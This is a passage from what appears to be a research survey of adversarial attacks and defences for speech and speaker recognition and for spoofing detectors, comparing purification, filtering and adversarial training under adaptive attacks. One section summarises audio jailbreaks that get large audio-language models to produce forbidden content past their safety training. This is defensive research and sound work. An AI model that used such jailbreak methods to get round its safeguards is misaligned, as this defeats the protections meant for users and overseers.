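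Without WaveGuard, the attacker needed a change of −45.3 dB, and filtering raised that by about 1 dB. Mel inversion and LPC broke only when the change was about 30 and 27 times as large, respectively, as on the unprotected recogniser. For comparison, the background noise of a quiet room is about 31 dB quieter than a person talking.

These differences were almost invisible under the fixed attack. All five transformations scored between 98.5% and 100% on it, but their AUCs under adaptive attack ranged from 0.11 to 0.97. Anyone choosing a transformation from the first test alone could easily have picked one of the three that failed the second.

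Mel inversion and LPC probably last longer because they discard most of what the attacker adds. Both rebuild the audio from a description of the speech, so a change survives only if it alters that description, which makes it harder to hide. Hussain and colleagues also argue that a speech recogniser is harder to attack than an image classifier, because the attacker has to get every part of a sentence right in both the original and the rebuilt audio.

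The adaptive test was careful. When a rough approximation of the gradient failed against Mel inversion and LPC, the researchers wrote versions of both that allowed a more accurate one. But they were attacking their own defence, on one recogniser. The quietest successful attack so far was at −15 dB, and the history of the temporal-dependency check is a reason to think quieter ones may also work. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of audio changes meant to protect voices from cloning, groups WaveGuard with transformations it calls easy to use but not effective.

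WaveGuard adds little delay. On an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds per recording, while Mel inversion added 0.6 seconds and LPC added 0.8. The second transcription can run at the same time as the first.

### Dompteur: removing what people cannot hear

WaveGuard's designers hoped to catch adversarial examples. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, assumed that attackers would always find some and tried to make them audible. Their defence works in three steps:

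1. Estimate, for every moment and frequency, how loud a sound must be for a person to hear it over the rest of the recording, and delete everything quieter. This uses the model of hearing from the MPEG-1 audio standard.
2. Delete everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech carries little information.
3. Retrain the recogniser, a system called Kaldi, on speech filtered in this way.

A margin Φ controls the first step. At Φ = 0, the filter deletes sound that a typical listener cannot hear, and at higher values it also deletes some audible sound.

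The second attack in Eisenhofer's comparison hides its changes in the inaudible parts of a recording that Dompteur deletes. Unmodified, it produced no adversarial examples against the defence. The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the system, included the filters in the attacker's calculation, and set no limit on the size of the change. They attacked 50 recordings of about five seconds, using the same target sentence each time. For each recording, they tried four settings of the attack and kept the least noisy success.

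| System | Successful attacks | Speech-to-noise ratio of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, ordinary attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack that hides its changes | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | |

A negative ratio means that the attacker's noise is stronger than the speech. Deleting only inaudible sound (Φ = 0) did little to stop the attacker, who succeeded every time but had to add about 5 dB more noise than the hiding attack on Kaldi. Resistance came from deleting sound that people can hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues summarise the effect as 24.33 dB of added noise, which compares the 37 successes of the hiding attack with the two successes at Φ = 12. Two recordings are a weak basis for an average,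 although the falling success rate is separate evidence of resistance.

The stronger filter made the recogniser less accurate. On ordinary speech, Kaldi got 5.9% of words wrong, while the retrained system got 6.1% wrong at Φ = 0 and 7.8% at Φ = 14. The type of recording also mattered. When the attacker started from music instead of speech, all 50 attacks succeeded at Φ = 0, with a ratio of 26 dB. That was slightly better for the attacker than the ordinary attack on unprotected Kaldi. At Φ = 12, only three of 50 succeeded.

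To find out whether people notice the noise, the researchers recruited 355 listeners online to rate the sound quality of clean recordings and adversarial examples from 0 to 100. The listeners clearly heard the difference in speech, music and birdsong, over both headphones and loudspeakers. However, they were concentrating on sound quality, and people who hear the noise may not recognise it as an attack. If nobody is in the room to hear it, a voice assistant will still carry out the command.

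The Dompteur paper also exposed a shortcut similar to countermeasures' reliance on silence. When the researchers deleted the inaudible parts of the test speech, unmodified Kaldi's error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7%, so it had been using sound that no listener could hear. Dompteur's error rate was nearly the same on filtered speech (6.1%) as on unfiltered speech (6.3%). As with silence, a cue that helped on ordinary data gave attackers something to exploit, but removing it did not stop attackers who could use other cues.

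### What the survey of voice defences found

Abdullah and colleagues found few defences to review. Their table lists five: four liveness detectors and the temporal-dependency check. They credit only one with stopping an attacker who knows how it works. That method, by Blue and colleagues, identifies loudspeakers from up to five metres away and does not rely on machine learning. Abdullah and colleagues count machine learning inside a detector as a weakness, because an attacker can target the detector too. Another method works only when the speaker is within 6 centimetres. They found no defence against attacks sent over the telephone network.

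They were also pessimistic about adversarial training because it may lower accuracy on ordinary speech, which would be a serious problem for a voice assistant. It may also be useless against attacks on a recogniser's early signal-processing stage. Such attacks change a recording in ways that disappear when the software reduces it to features, so the network can receive nearly identical features from an attack and a harmless recording. Training cannot teach the network to separate identical inputs, and trying might reduce accuracy on both.

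Abdullah and colleagues based this argument on how the systems work and did not train a defended recogniser themselves. A later experiment only partly supports their argument.

### Diffusion purification on spoken digits

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, introduced AudioPure and compared it with adversarial training under the same attacks. A diffusion model learns to turn pure noise into realistic speech by removing a little noise at a time. AudioPure uses only the last few of those steps:

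1. Add a small amount of random noise to the incoming recording, enough to swamp any change an attacker has made.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise again, which should leave clean speech without the attacker's change.
3. Pass the result to the existing recogniser, which needs no retraining.

AudioPure first computes √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where x is the recording, z is random noise, and a starts near 1 and shrinks with each noise step. By default it takes three of the model's 200 noise steps, which on the model's noise schedule adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024, on a scale where the waveform runs from −1 to 1. The attacker in the main test could change each sample by at most 0.002, so the standard deviation of the defence's noise was about twelve times that limit.

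The recogniser had to identify spoken digits from zero to nine. The attacker knew the whole defence and could compute exact gradients through the purification. Besides attacks that limited the change to each sample, the researchers tested attacks that limited the overall energy of the change, and FAKEBOB, which only queries the system. The table gives the share of digits recognised correctly.

| Defence | No attack | Limit on each sample | Limit on overall energy | Query-only attack |
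|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

Adversarial training did not lower accuracy on ordinary recordings here, contrary to the survey's first objection, although recognising ten digits is an easy task. The training used only attacks with a limit on each sample, and accuracy fell by another six points when the attacker faced the energy limit instead. ASVspoof countermeasures also did worse on unfamiliar types of attack, but S10's effect on those of 2015 was much more severe. AudioPure's accuracy did not fall under the energy limit, but adversarial training did better than AudioPure against the query-only attack.

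Wu and colleagues took several precautions that Yang's team had not. They increased the number of attack steps until the result stopped changing, at about 70. Because AudioPure is random, they also had the attacker average over repeated runs, which barely strengthened the attack. Accuracy with three noise steps fell to 53% when the attacker could alter each sample by up to 0.016, eight times the usual limit, even though the attack ran for only ten steps. Five noise steps raised accuracy to 69%, but at the smallest limit they did worse than three (84% against 89%), since more noise also destroys more of the speech.

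A mathematical proof also guaranteed a correct answer on 40% of digits for any change with an energy measure up to 0.25. In the experiment, AudioPure was correct on 84% against attacks of almost the same size. The proof applies to a much noisier version of the system, so the gap does not mean that a better attack would break the other 44%, but it might break some of them.

Even with this caveat, AudioPure's result is among the best for any defence in this field, and it came from a test in which the attacker had full knowledge. The main limitation is that the task was recognising one of ten digits, which is much simpler than transcribing a sentence.

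### Purification on whole sentences

In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) applied the same purifier to sentences. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to hide a command in each of 900 recordings, one to seven seconds long, then passed the altered recordings through two noise steps before DeepSpeech transcribed them.

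| Sentences | Attack succeeds, unprotected | Attack succeeds, purified | Characters correct, ordinary speech (before → after purifying) | Characters correct, attacked speech (before → after purifying) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71% | 0% | 78% → 65% | 19% → 46% |
| Medium | 91% | 0% | 86% → 67% | 21% → 40% |
| Long | 94% | 0% | 86% → 65% | 25% → 40% |

Purification removed the attacker's sentence every time but did not recover the speaker's. Fewer than half of the characters in transcripts of attacked recordings were correct after purification, and accuracy on ordinary speech fell by 13 to 21 percentage points.

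Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier as a detector, comparing transcripts from before and after purification as WaveGuard does. It caught at least 94% of the adversarial recordings but flagged 19% to 24% of ordinary ones. A home assistant that rejected one command in five would be unusable, and Hussain and colleagues had already warned that such products need extremely few false alarms. Checking a recording of six to seven seconds took 8.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

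The researchers computed every adversarial example against DeepSpeech alone, so the 0% result applies to an attacker who does not know about the defence. Rounding detected the same kind of attack with 98.5% accuracy in WaveGuard's fixed test, but did worse than chance against an adaptive attacker. The digit experiment gives some reason to expect purification to do better than rounding against such an attacker, but the DeepSpeech experiment cannot confirm this for sentences.

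Researchers can also continue to accept old results after they have been refuted. Tramèr and colleagues beat the temporal-dependency check, which uses the links between neighbouring sounds to detect attacks, every time. Four years later, Kühne and colleagues credited detection based on the same principle with leading results against strong adaptive attacks.

Researchers have since extended purification. WavePurifier, listed in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), handles longer utterances in several stages. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) re-examines AudioPure for speaker verification.

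### Whisper and language models that accept speech

DeepSpeech and Kaldi are small by current standards, and newer work targets Whisper, OpenAI's family of large speech recognisers. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, describes earlier attacks on such recognisers as highly effective and transferable, whereas Abdullah and colleagues had found that optimised attacks almost never transferred between models. Abdullah's team had concluded that researchers should concentrate on attacks that need no access to the model. Eisenhofer and colleagues took the opposite view, that an attacker can build a copy of a system from its answers and attack the copy. If attacks now transfer, the view of Eisenhofer's team is the safer basis for testing.

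Shen studied attacks that suppress part of Whisper's transcript and found that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, could be an effective defence. In Wu's digit experiment, a recogniser with a low-pass filter had 1% accuracy when the attacker knew about the filter. Wu's experiment used a different task and a much smaller model, but the obvious next step is to test Shen's filter against an attacker who knows about it before anyone relies on it.

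*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested adversarial training and audio preprocessing on Whisper-small. Both defences suit attacks that add a small change directly to the waveform. The paper's attack instead alters the features of the speech and uses a vocoder to produce the audio, and it remained effective against both. The researchers generated the adversarial examples before running them against the defences, so this was a new kind of attack that the defences were not designed for, not one tailored to each defence. This failure is the closest in speech recognition to the ASVspoof pattern.

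Some language models now take speech as input and answer it directly, and attackers can use audio to make them produce forbidden content. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compared attacks and defences on ten such models with freely available weights. It measured how often attacks succeeded, how often the models refused harmless requests, and the delay each method added. Defences that resisted attacks better tended to make the models less useful for harmless requests. One of the strongest attacks tries acoustic variations of a request until one succeeds, so it searches using feedback, though it was not designed around a particular defence. Otherwise, the paper tests representative attacks against representative defences. This is closer to ASVspoof's design than to the method of Nasr and colleagues, who built the strongest attack they could for each defence.

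*AudioJailbreak* (2025) found no defences made for audio jailbreaks, so it borrowed two from text, which add reminders or examples of safe behaviour to the model's instructions. It also tested audio filters and a separate model that screens requests and answers. The stronger attacker's success rate fell under these defences but stayed above 20%. The researchers suspect that even a weakened adversarial change has many ways to take effect because the model can give so many different answers. Some recordings also got past the model's safety training with no adversarial change, so a defence that only removes such changes cannot stop them.

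## How defences for speaker recognition held up under stronger tests

An attacker has to control every word of the transcript to make a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence. A speaker recogniser gives one answer per recording, so the attacker has much less to control. Chen and colleagues compared defences for speaker recognition under a single protocol and counted any wrong name as a successful attack, because untargeted attacks are harder to stop.

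### Twenty-two transformations, tested twice

Chen and colleagues applied each transformation to the audio before it reached the same speaker identifier, which had ten enrolled speakers, and attacked 1,000 recordings. Most of the attacks could change each sample in a recording by at most 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Four attacks had full access to the identifier. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient. PGD takes many small steps and, after each one, pulls the change back within a set limit. The other two use a loss function that Carlini and Wagner designed for classifiers. One keeps the change within the limit, and the other has no limit but searches for the change with the least energy.

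The remaining three attacks had access only to the system's output for the audio submitted. FAKEBOB estimates the gradient from the identifier's scores. SirenAttack moves a swarm of candidate changes towards the best one found so far. Kenansville splits a recording into components and rebuilds it from only some of them.

In the first round, the attackers did not know about the defences. The table gives the identifier's accuracy for a selection of the 22.

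| Transformation | Ordinary speech | PGD, 100 steps | Least-energy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 0% | 84.6% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 0% | 87.4% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4% | 0% | 87.6% |
| Rounding to multiples of 512 | 86.8% | 67.2% | 86.8% |
| Added random noise | 89.2% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Feature compression (FeCo) | 94.0% | 20.8% | 91.4% |

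FeCo, the researchers' own defence, groups similar frames of a recording and replaces each group with its average. The grouping starts from random points, so the result differs from run to run.

Every transformation in the table looks good in the last column because the least-energy attack, in this setting, produces only a barely wrong answer, which almost any disturbance undoes. PGD continues to strengthen its examples after the answer has changed. Those examples still worked after the filter and both kinds of MP3 compression, even though the attacker had not planned for them. Testing with only the least-energy attack would therefore have made MP3 look like an effective defence.

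### Why rounding and randomness look strong

In the second round, the attackers knew the defence and included it in their calculations. Rounding and randomness disrupt the gradient, as they did in the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, so an attack that ignored this disruption would have stalled and made the defence look strong.

For rounding, the attackers borrowed Athalye's approximation, which treats the step as if it did nothing. For randomness, they ran the defence R times and followed the gradient of

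the average over r = 1, …, R of L(g_r(x + d), y),

where g_r is the transformation with its r-th random draw, y is the true speaker and L measures the error.

Rounding did worse against both white-box and black-box attackers once they used these methods. With variable bit rates, AAC lost 70 points of accuracy and MP3 lost 60 under the least-energy attack, and the attacker needed a change at most about 4 dB louder. With constant bit rates, the approximation failed because it treats compression as leaving the audio unchanged, and these settings alter the audio too much for that. The least-energy attack still made progress, but it needed a change 18 to 20 dB louder. The pattern reversed under FAKEBOB, which needs no gradient. Constant-rate AAC lost 53 points and constant-rate MP3 lost 17, while the variable-rate versions became more accurate than before.

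Chen and colleagues do not conclude from the constant-rate result that the defence is secure. They expect an attack with a better approximation to succeed, for example one that first aligns the compressed audio with the original in time. Random noise and FeCo both failed against white-box attackers who averaged over runs. FeCo withstood all three black-box attacks and random noise withstood two, but the researchers also name a stronger search that might succeed.

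Some defences held up only because there was a tight limit on how much the attack could change the audio. Average smoothing and down-sampling resisted an adapted SirenAttack when the limit was 0.002. When the limit was ten times larger, accuracy against the ordinary attack was 43% with average smoothing and 53% with down-sampling, and accuracy against the adapted attack was zero with both.

The researchers also tested the transformations against cloned voices, which links this work to spoofing. With no defence, the identifier mistook a clone for the victim 96% of the time. Random noise, which had kept accuracy at 95% against the unadapted FAKEBOB attack, lowered the clones' success rate only to 72%. Median smoothing, the best transformation, lowered it to 66%. Transformations work by disrupting delicate adversarial changes, which a clone does not depend on. Adding an adversarial change to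 the clone raised the success rate against median smoothing to 85%.

### Approximate and exact gradients

Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, tested four defences that process the audio before it reaches the recogniser. Randomised smoothing adds noise. Defense-GAN and a variational autoencoder each use a generative model of clean speech to rebuild the recording's spectrogram (its mix of frequencies over time). Parallel WaveGAN, a vocoder, reduces the recording to a spectrogram and generates a new waveform from it.

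The researchers dismissed non-adaptive tests as too flattering and used attackers who took the defence into account. The task was to name one of 40 speakers from 1,283 recordings. For the vocoder and the autoencoder they compared two levels of knowledge. One attacker could run the defence but had to approximate its gradient, and the other had all its parameters and could compute the gradient exactly. These are the accuracies under BIM, a version of PGD without a random start, when each sample could change by up to 0.01:

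| Defence | Approximate gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, with the recogniser retrained | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Vocoder | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Noise, then vocoder | 96.9% | 86.7% |
| Noise alone | | 97.7% |

Both columns come from adaptive attacks, but the vocoder's accuracy is almost 99 points lower with exact gradients than with approximate ones. Running the approximate attack for 50 or 100 steps instead of seven barely reduced the vocoder's accuracy, so a longer attack of the same kind would not have exposed the weakness. The study's main result, an average accuracy of 93% for noise followed by the vocoder, was also measured with approximate gradients. With exact gradients, the combination did worse at this limit than noise alone.

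Noise seems to be the exception, but Chen and colleagues argue that Joshi's team tested it with an attack that did not deal properly with the randomness. In the Chen team's own tests, noise stopped working against attackers who averaged over many runs. However, Chen's team left the recogniser unchanged in that test, whereas Joshi's team retrained theirs on noisy speech, which should give some real protection. The 97.7% is probably too high, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

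The defences did far worse at speaker verification. A BIM attack limited to 0.001 raised the verifier's EER from 2.2% to 50%, and the vocoder did not lower it. Adding noise before the vocoder reduced the EER under attack to 28% but raised the EER on ordinary speech to 21%, which is too high for a bank to use the system even without attacks.

### Adversarial training and attacks left out of it

Adversarial training is the defence most exposed to ASVspoof's problem, because engineers must choose which attacks to train on. Joshi and colleagues trained one recogniser on single-step FGSM attacks and another on multi-step PGD attacks, both with a limit of 0.01, then attacked both recognisers with several methods.

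| Training attack | Ordinary speech | FGSM | BIM | Least-energy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| FGSM | 71.9% | 95.8% | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| PGD | 70.9% | 55.8% | 39.2% | 32.5% |

The recogniser trained on the matching kind of attack was the most accurate against FGSM and against BIM. Training on PGD made the recogniser much less accurate against FGSM than having no defence. Both adversarially trained recognisers also lost almost 30 points of accuracy on ordinary speech. Smaller training limits reduced this loss but gave less protection.

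In voice cloning, it mattered more whether the defence was trained on the stronger or the weaker attack. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses*, attacked software that reads text aloud in the voice of a short sample. They altered the sample so that the software would produce somebody else's voice. One attack used PGD and the other used Adam, a standard optimiser. Without a defence, both succeeded in over 99% of cases. After the speaker model was trained on Adam attacks, 9.7% of Adam attacks and 37.9% of PGD attacks still succeeded. After it was trained on PGD attacks, 4.0% of PGD attacks and 1.6% of Adam attacks did. Training on the stronger attack thus also protected against the weaker one, although the two are fairly similar, since both follow gradients under the same limit. The training raised the speaker model's EER on ordinary speech from 0.96% to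 2.35% with Adam and 4.63% with PGD.

Chen and colleagues tested adversarial training against a wider range of attacks, using a network that identified 251 speakers. They trained the network on adversarial examples generated with ten-step PGD, with and without built-in transformations, and every attacker knew the full defence.

| Defence | Ordinary speech | PGD, 100 steps | Least-energy attack | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
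|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 95.7% | 53.8% | 0% | 85.6% | 0.03% |
| With median smoothing | 92.8% | 44.1% | 0% | 76.4% | 0.2% |
| With random noise | 95.6% | 59.2% | 9.3% | 94.7% | 39.8% |
| With FeCo | 97.8% | 85.5% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 39.9% |

Training on PGD also worked well against FAKEBOB, which approximates the same kind of search. It made the least-energy attack's change about 19 dB louder, although the attack still always succeeded. It did nothing against Kenansville, which removes parts of the speech without following a gradient and so has little in common with the training attacks. Adding Kenansville examples to the training brought no improvement and badly hurt accuracy on ordinary speech. ASVspoof detectors usually recover once their training includes the attack that beat them, so this failure is harder to repair than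 most of those in the spoofing record.

FeCo with adversarial training held up best. Its designers attacked it much harder than the other defences, using 1,000 of the recordings. They raised the number of averaged runs until accuracy stopped falling, which took 275 runs per step, and also tuned the step size. Accuracy under PGD fell to 60.6%, against 47.0% for adversarial training alone under its own best attack, so the advantage from adding FeCo shrank from 32 points to less than 14. The combined defence still forced the attacker to query the model 27,500 times per recording instead of 100. A strong enough least-energy attack could succeed almost every time, but only by changing the recording in a clearly audible way. Only FeCo's designers ran these tests, which is also a weakness of the tests of WaveGuard.

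### Detectors and attack types they had not met

*Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification* reports the detector experiment closest to ASVspoof's design. The detector's EER rose by about 50 points when only one of the experiment's two attack methods was used in training.

The two attack methods were BIM, which shifts every value in the speech features slightly, and JSMA, which alters one value at a time, choosing the one that affects the verifier most. A detector trained on BIM was useless against JSMA, while one trained on JSMA kept some ability to catch BIM. Training on both brought the EER below 1% on each, but the experiment did not test whether that detector could catch a third method.

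The detector generalised just as unevenly across loudness levels. After training on the quietest BIM changes, it caught louder ones with 99.8% accuracy. After training on the loudest, its accuracy on the quietest was 49%, about what it would get by labelling everything genuine. An attacker who wants to stay inaudible will choose quiet changes, so a developer should train on those.

One apparent failure was a calibration problem. When the examples came from an unfamiliar verifier, accuracy at the fixed threshold fell as low as 72%, although the EER was 6.27%. The detector still ranked most recordings correctly, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, a fault that actDCF reveals in countermeasures.

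Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to give each attack a recognisable signature, much as a speaker model does for voices. With eight attack types in training, the network identified the attack, or correctly reported that there was none, 90% of the time. They then removed the three Carlini-Wagner attacks from training and tested whether the system could tell if two recordings contained the same attack.

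| Detector | Attack types in training | Result on those types | Result on types left out | Attack on the detector itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification* | BIM | EER 0.18% | EER 50.55% (JSMA) | None |
| Same | JSMA | EER 0.46% | EER 10.15% (BIM) | None |
| Villalba and colleagues | FGSM and PGD types | EER 12.6% | EER 41.5% (Carlini-Wagner types) | None |
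| Li and colleagues | Adam and PGD | All caught | Left for later work | None |

Villalba's task is harder than telling altered recordings from clean ones, so the 41.5% figure does not mean that nearly half of the unfamiliar attacks would pass as ordinary speech. The team also tried to detect when an attack was of an unknown type, with an EER of about 19%. An operator could use such a warning to collect new attacks and retrain, which the ASVspoof task does not require.

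The same networks repeated the 2021 deepfake failure on genuine speech. They correctly labelled 98.8% of unaltered recordings from VoxCeleb2, the celebrity collection that also supplied their training data, but only 31% of those from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. They labelled the other 69% as attacks. The LibriSpeech test used just 100 utterances, but the drop is too large for the small sample alone to explain. Low scores on a new collection can therefore come from unfamiliar speakers and microphones here too, and Li's perfect score came from attacks and speech much like those in training.

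### Purifiers under an informed attacker

More recent work has studied purification for speaker verification. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, published in July 2026, began with a modern verifier that had an EER of 1.25%. A 50-step gradient attack raised the EER to 69.35%, so impostors tended to score higher than genuine speakers.

The researchers first tested the parts of AudioPure separately. The full method, which adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, reduced the EER under attack to 3.85%. Adding the noise without removing it gave 4.05%, in about a tenth of the time. Without the noise, the EER stayed at 69.35%. They concluded that the noise provides nearly all the protection and trained a network to predict more useful noise for each recording. One version adds the predicted noise directly, and the other mixes it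 with the speech in the proportions that a diffusion model uses.

Then they gave the attacker the purifier as well, with gradients through the whole system:

| Purifier | EER, ordinary speech | EER, attacker ignores purifier | EER, attacker knows purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Predicted noise, added directly | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
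| Predicted noise, diffusion mix, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Predicted noise, diffusion mix, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Random noise had the lowest EER under the fixed attack and the second highest under the adaptive one. This also complicates the conclusion about AudioPure. One step of AudioPure adds about as much noise as the random-noise defence, but AudioPure held up far better against an informed attacker. Removing the noise may give real protection, or it may just make the gradient harder to follow. The study does not describe averaging over the random noise, and Chen and colleagues had to do this 275 times per step to get the full effect against FeCo. The EERs of 9% to 11% could therefore rise under an attack that included such averaging.

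A purifier can also act as a detector if the system flags recordings whose verification score changes a lot after purification. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary recordings, the diffusion mix caught 96.6% of examples from a 50-step PGD attack and random noise caught 94.6%. The predictor was trained on this attack, whereas random noise needs no training, so the diffusion mix's two-point advantage may be smaller on other attacks. The researchers did not attack the detector.

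The same study allows a small comparison between unseen and adaptive attacks on the same defences. Both versions of the predictor were trained on PGD attacks that limit the overall energy of the change. The 50-step attack in the table was new to them because it limits the change to each sample instead and builds up momentum from step to step. Compared with the familiar attack, it raised the EER of the direct version by 0.55 points and that of the one-step diffusion mix by 0.90. FAKEBOB, which was also new, succeeded about 3% of the time against each, down from 77% without a defence. These results suggested that the two versions were about equally robust. But when the attacker knew the purifier, the direct version's EER rose by 47 points and the diffusion mix's by 7.

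## Adversarial attacks on the spoofing detectors themselves

Like speech and speaker recognisers, countermeasures are usually neural networks, so an attacker can compute changes to the audio that fool them. Researchers can therefore use one set of recordings to measure how many errors a detector makes on unfamiliar synthesisers and how many more it makes when someone alters the fakes to get past it.

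### The first attacks, in 2019

For *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (2019), Liu, Wu and colleagues built three detectors modelled on those of two ASVspoof 2019 teams. They altered each recording's spectrogram with single-step FGSM or multi-step PGD and turned the result back into audio. The table gives EERs under PGD for three limits on how much any spectrogram value could change.

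| Detector | Familiar attacks | 2019 test, unaltered | Limit 0.1 | Limit 1 | Limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, 10 million parameters | 0.05% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 54.4% | 93.1% |
| LCNN, 0.5 million parameters | 0.002% | 6.2% | 17.4% | 73.6% | 89.8% |
| SENet, 0.5 million parameters | 0% | 6.1% | 13.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

These detectors did four to six percentage points worse on the test, where most attacks were unfamiliar, than on familiar attacks. Adversarial changes within the middle limit worsened their results by another 51 to 67 points. Even the largest changes were hard to hear. Five listeners compared 50 altered recordings with the originals, trying to say which of the two matched a reference, and were right 48.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

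The changes also worked on detectors other than the one used to compute them. They transferred best between the two LCNNs, which share a design. Changes computed on the large network did more damage to the small ones than changes computed on the small ones did to the large one. Abdullah and colleagues had found almost no such transfer between speech recognisers, so an attacker without a copy of the target seems more likely to succeed against a spoofing detector than against a speech recogniser.

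### One filter for each synthesiser

Most early attacks computed a new change for every recording, and a slight distortion could make the attack fail. *Malafide* describes an attack that needs only one filter for each spoofing system. The filter works rather like an equaliser with a little echo, and the attacker can apply it in real time to any sentence the system produces. It is tuned to raise a detector's scores for that system's fakes while limiting distortion, so that the voice still resembles the victim's. One filter tuned against RawNet2 mainly muted a few narrow frequency bands, which suggests that the detector relied on traces of the spoofing system in those bands.

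The researchers tuned filters for the 13 attacks in the 2019 test on half of the test recordings and measured the damage on the other half. They used three detectors: AASIST, RawNet2 and one based on the foundation model wav2vec 2.0. Each entry in the table is the highest EER among seven filter lengths.

| Detector under attack | No filter | Filter tuned on AASIST | Filter tuned on RawNet2 | Filter tuned on wav2vec 2.0 detector |
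|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.71% | 13.87% | 2.35% | 0.23% |
| RawNet2 | 3.29% | 23.93% | 21.95% | 12.00% |
| wav2vec 2.0 detector | 1.01% | 3.63% | 1.83% | 12.30% |

When the attacker had full access to the detector, the one built on the foundation model did only slightly better than AASIST, with an error rate of 12.3% against 13.9%. Filters tuned on another detector were much less effective against either of them, and some made the fakes easier to detect. RawNet2 was vulnerable to every filter. It did worse against a filter tuned on AASIST than against any tuned on RawNet2 itself, so even with full access the search had not found the worst filter for it.

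The foundation model's advantage was much clearer when the researchers combined each detector with a speaker verifier. With filters of one fixed length, each tuned on the detector under attack, the combined system's EER rose from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST, but only from 1.46% to 1.57% with the wav2vec 2.0 detector. The researchers think fooling the larger model takes more distortion, which makes the fake sound less like the victim, so the verifier rejects it. They did not tune a filter against the detector and verifier together, and they suggest that such an attack might expose weaknesses even in systems that use foundation models.

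### Seven adversarial attacks in ASVspoof 5

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 used Malafide and a second filter, Malacopula, which targets the verifier. In *Malacopula*, Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024) tuned each filter for one victim and one synthesiser, to bring the fake's embedding closer to that of the victim's real speech. They tuned the filters on one verifier, used a second to pick the best version, and tested on a third. The filtered fakes fooled all three more often than the unfiltered ones, and the first most of all.

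The attacker's filter lowered an automatic estimate of speech quality from typical values of 3 to 4 to between 1 and 2. AASIST generally detected the filtered fakes better than the unfiltered ones, although it had not been trained on filtered speech. Its EER rose for only two of the 13 synthesisers, and only slightly. Todisco and colleagues caution that they used clean recordings, and that the distortion might be harder to spot in ordinary recordings because it resembles background or channel noise.

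The ASVspoof 5 test set contained these filtered attacks:

| Unfiltered attack | With Malafide | With Malacopula | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17, speech synthesis | A18 | | A30 |
| A09, speech synthesis | A23 | | |
| A12, joined recordings | A20 | | |
| A22, speech synthesis | | A31 | |
| A25, voice conversion | | A32 | |
| A26, voice conversion | | A27 | |

A09 and A12 also appeared unfiltered in the development data, so entrants could study both synthesisers. Contributors had used AASIST, RawNet2 and LCNN networks as surrogate detectors to tune the underlying synthesisers, according to the 2024 overview by Wang and colleagues. Those networks were closer to the closed-condition entries than to the foundation models that dominated the open condition.

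In the 2026 evaluation, Wang and colleagues used the better half of the entries to compare A17 and A26 with and without filters. For stand-alone detectors in the closed condition, adding Malafide to A17 (A18) raised the detection cost substantially. Adding Malacopula to A26 (A27) raised it less, as did adding both filters to A17 (A30), so Malacopula seems to have undone part of Malafide's effect. AASIST's results on Malacopula suggest that this is because the extra distortion is itself a trace of tampering.

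The best closed-condition detector, from team T32, even had a lower detection cost on A27 and A30 than on the unfiltered versions. For systems that included a verifier, however, Malacopula raised the median a-DCF by more than 0.1 on both attacks, as its designers intended. A25 fooled the organisers' verifier less than any other attack, but its Malacopula-filtered version, A32, was more of a threat.

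Under the open condition, detection costs fell for every kind of attack. The gap between adversarial and ordinary fakes narrowed a great deal, but the adversarial ones were generally still harder to detect. The hardest attack overall, the YourTTS clone A28, had no adversarial filter. Among the filtered attacks, A18 was the easiest and A30 the hardest for systems with a verifier.

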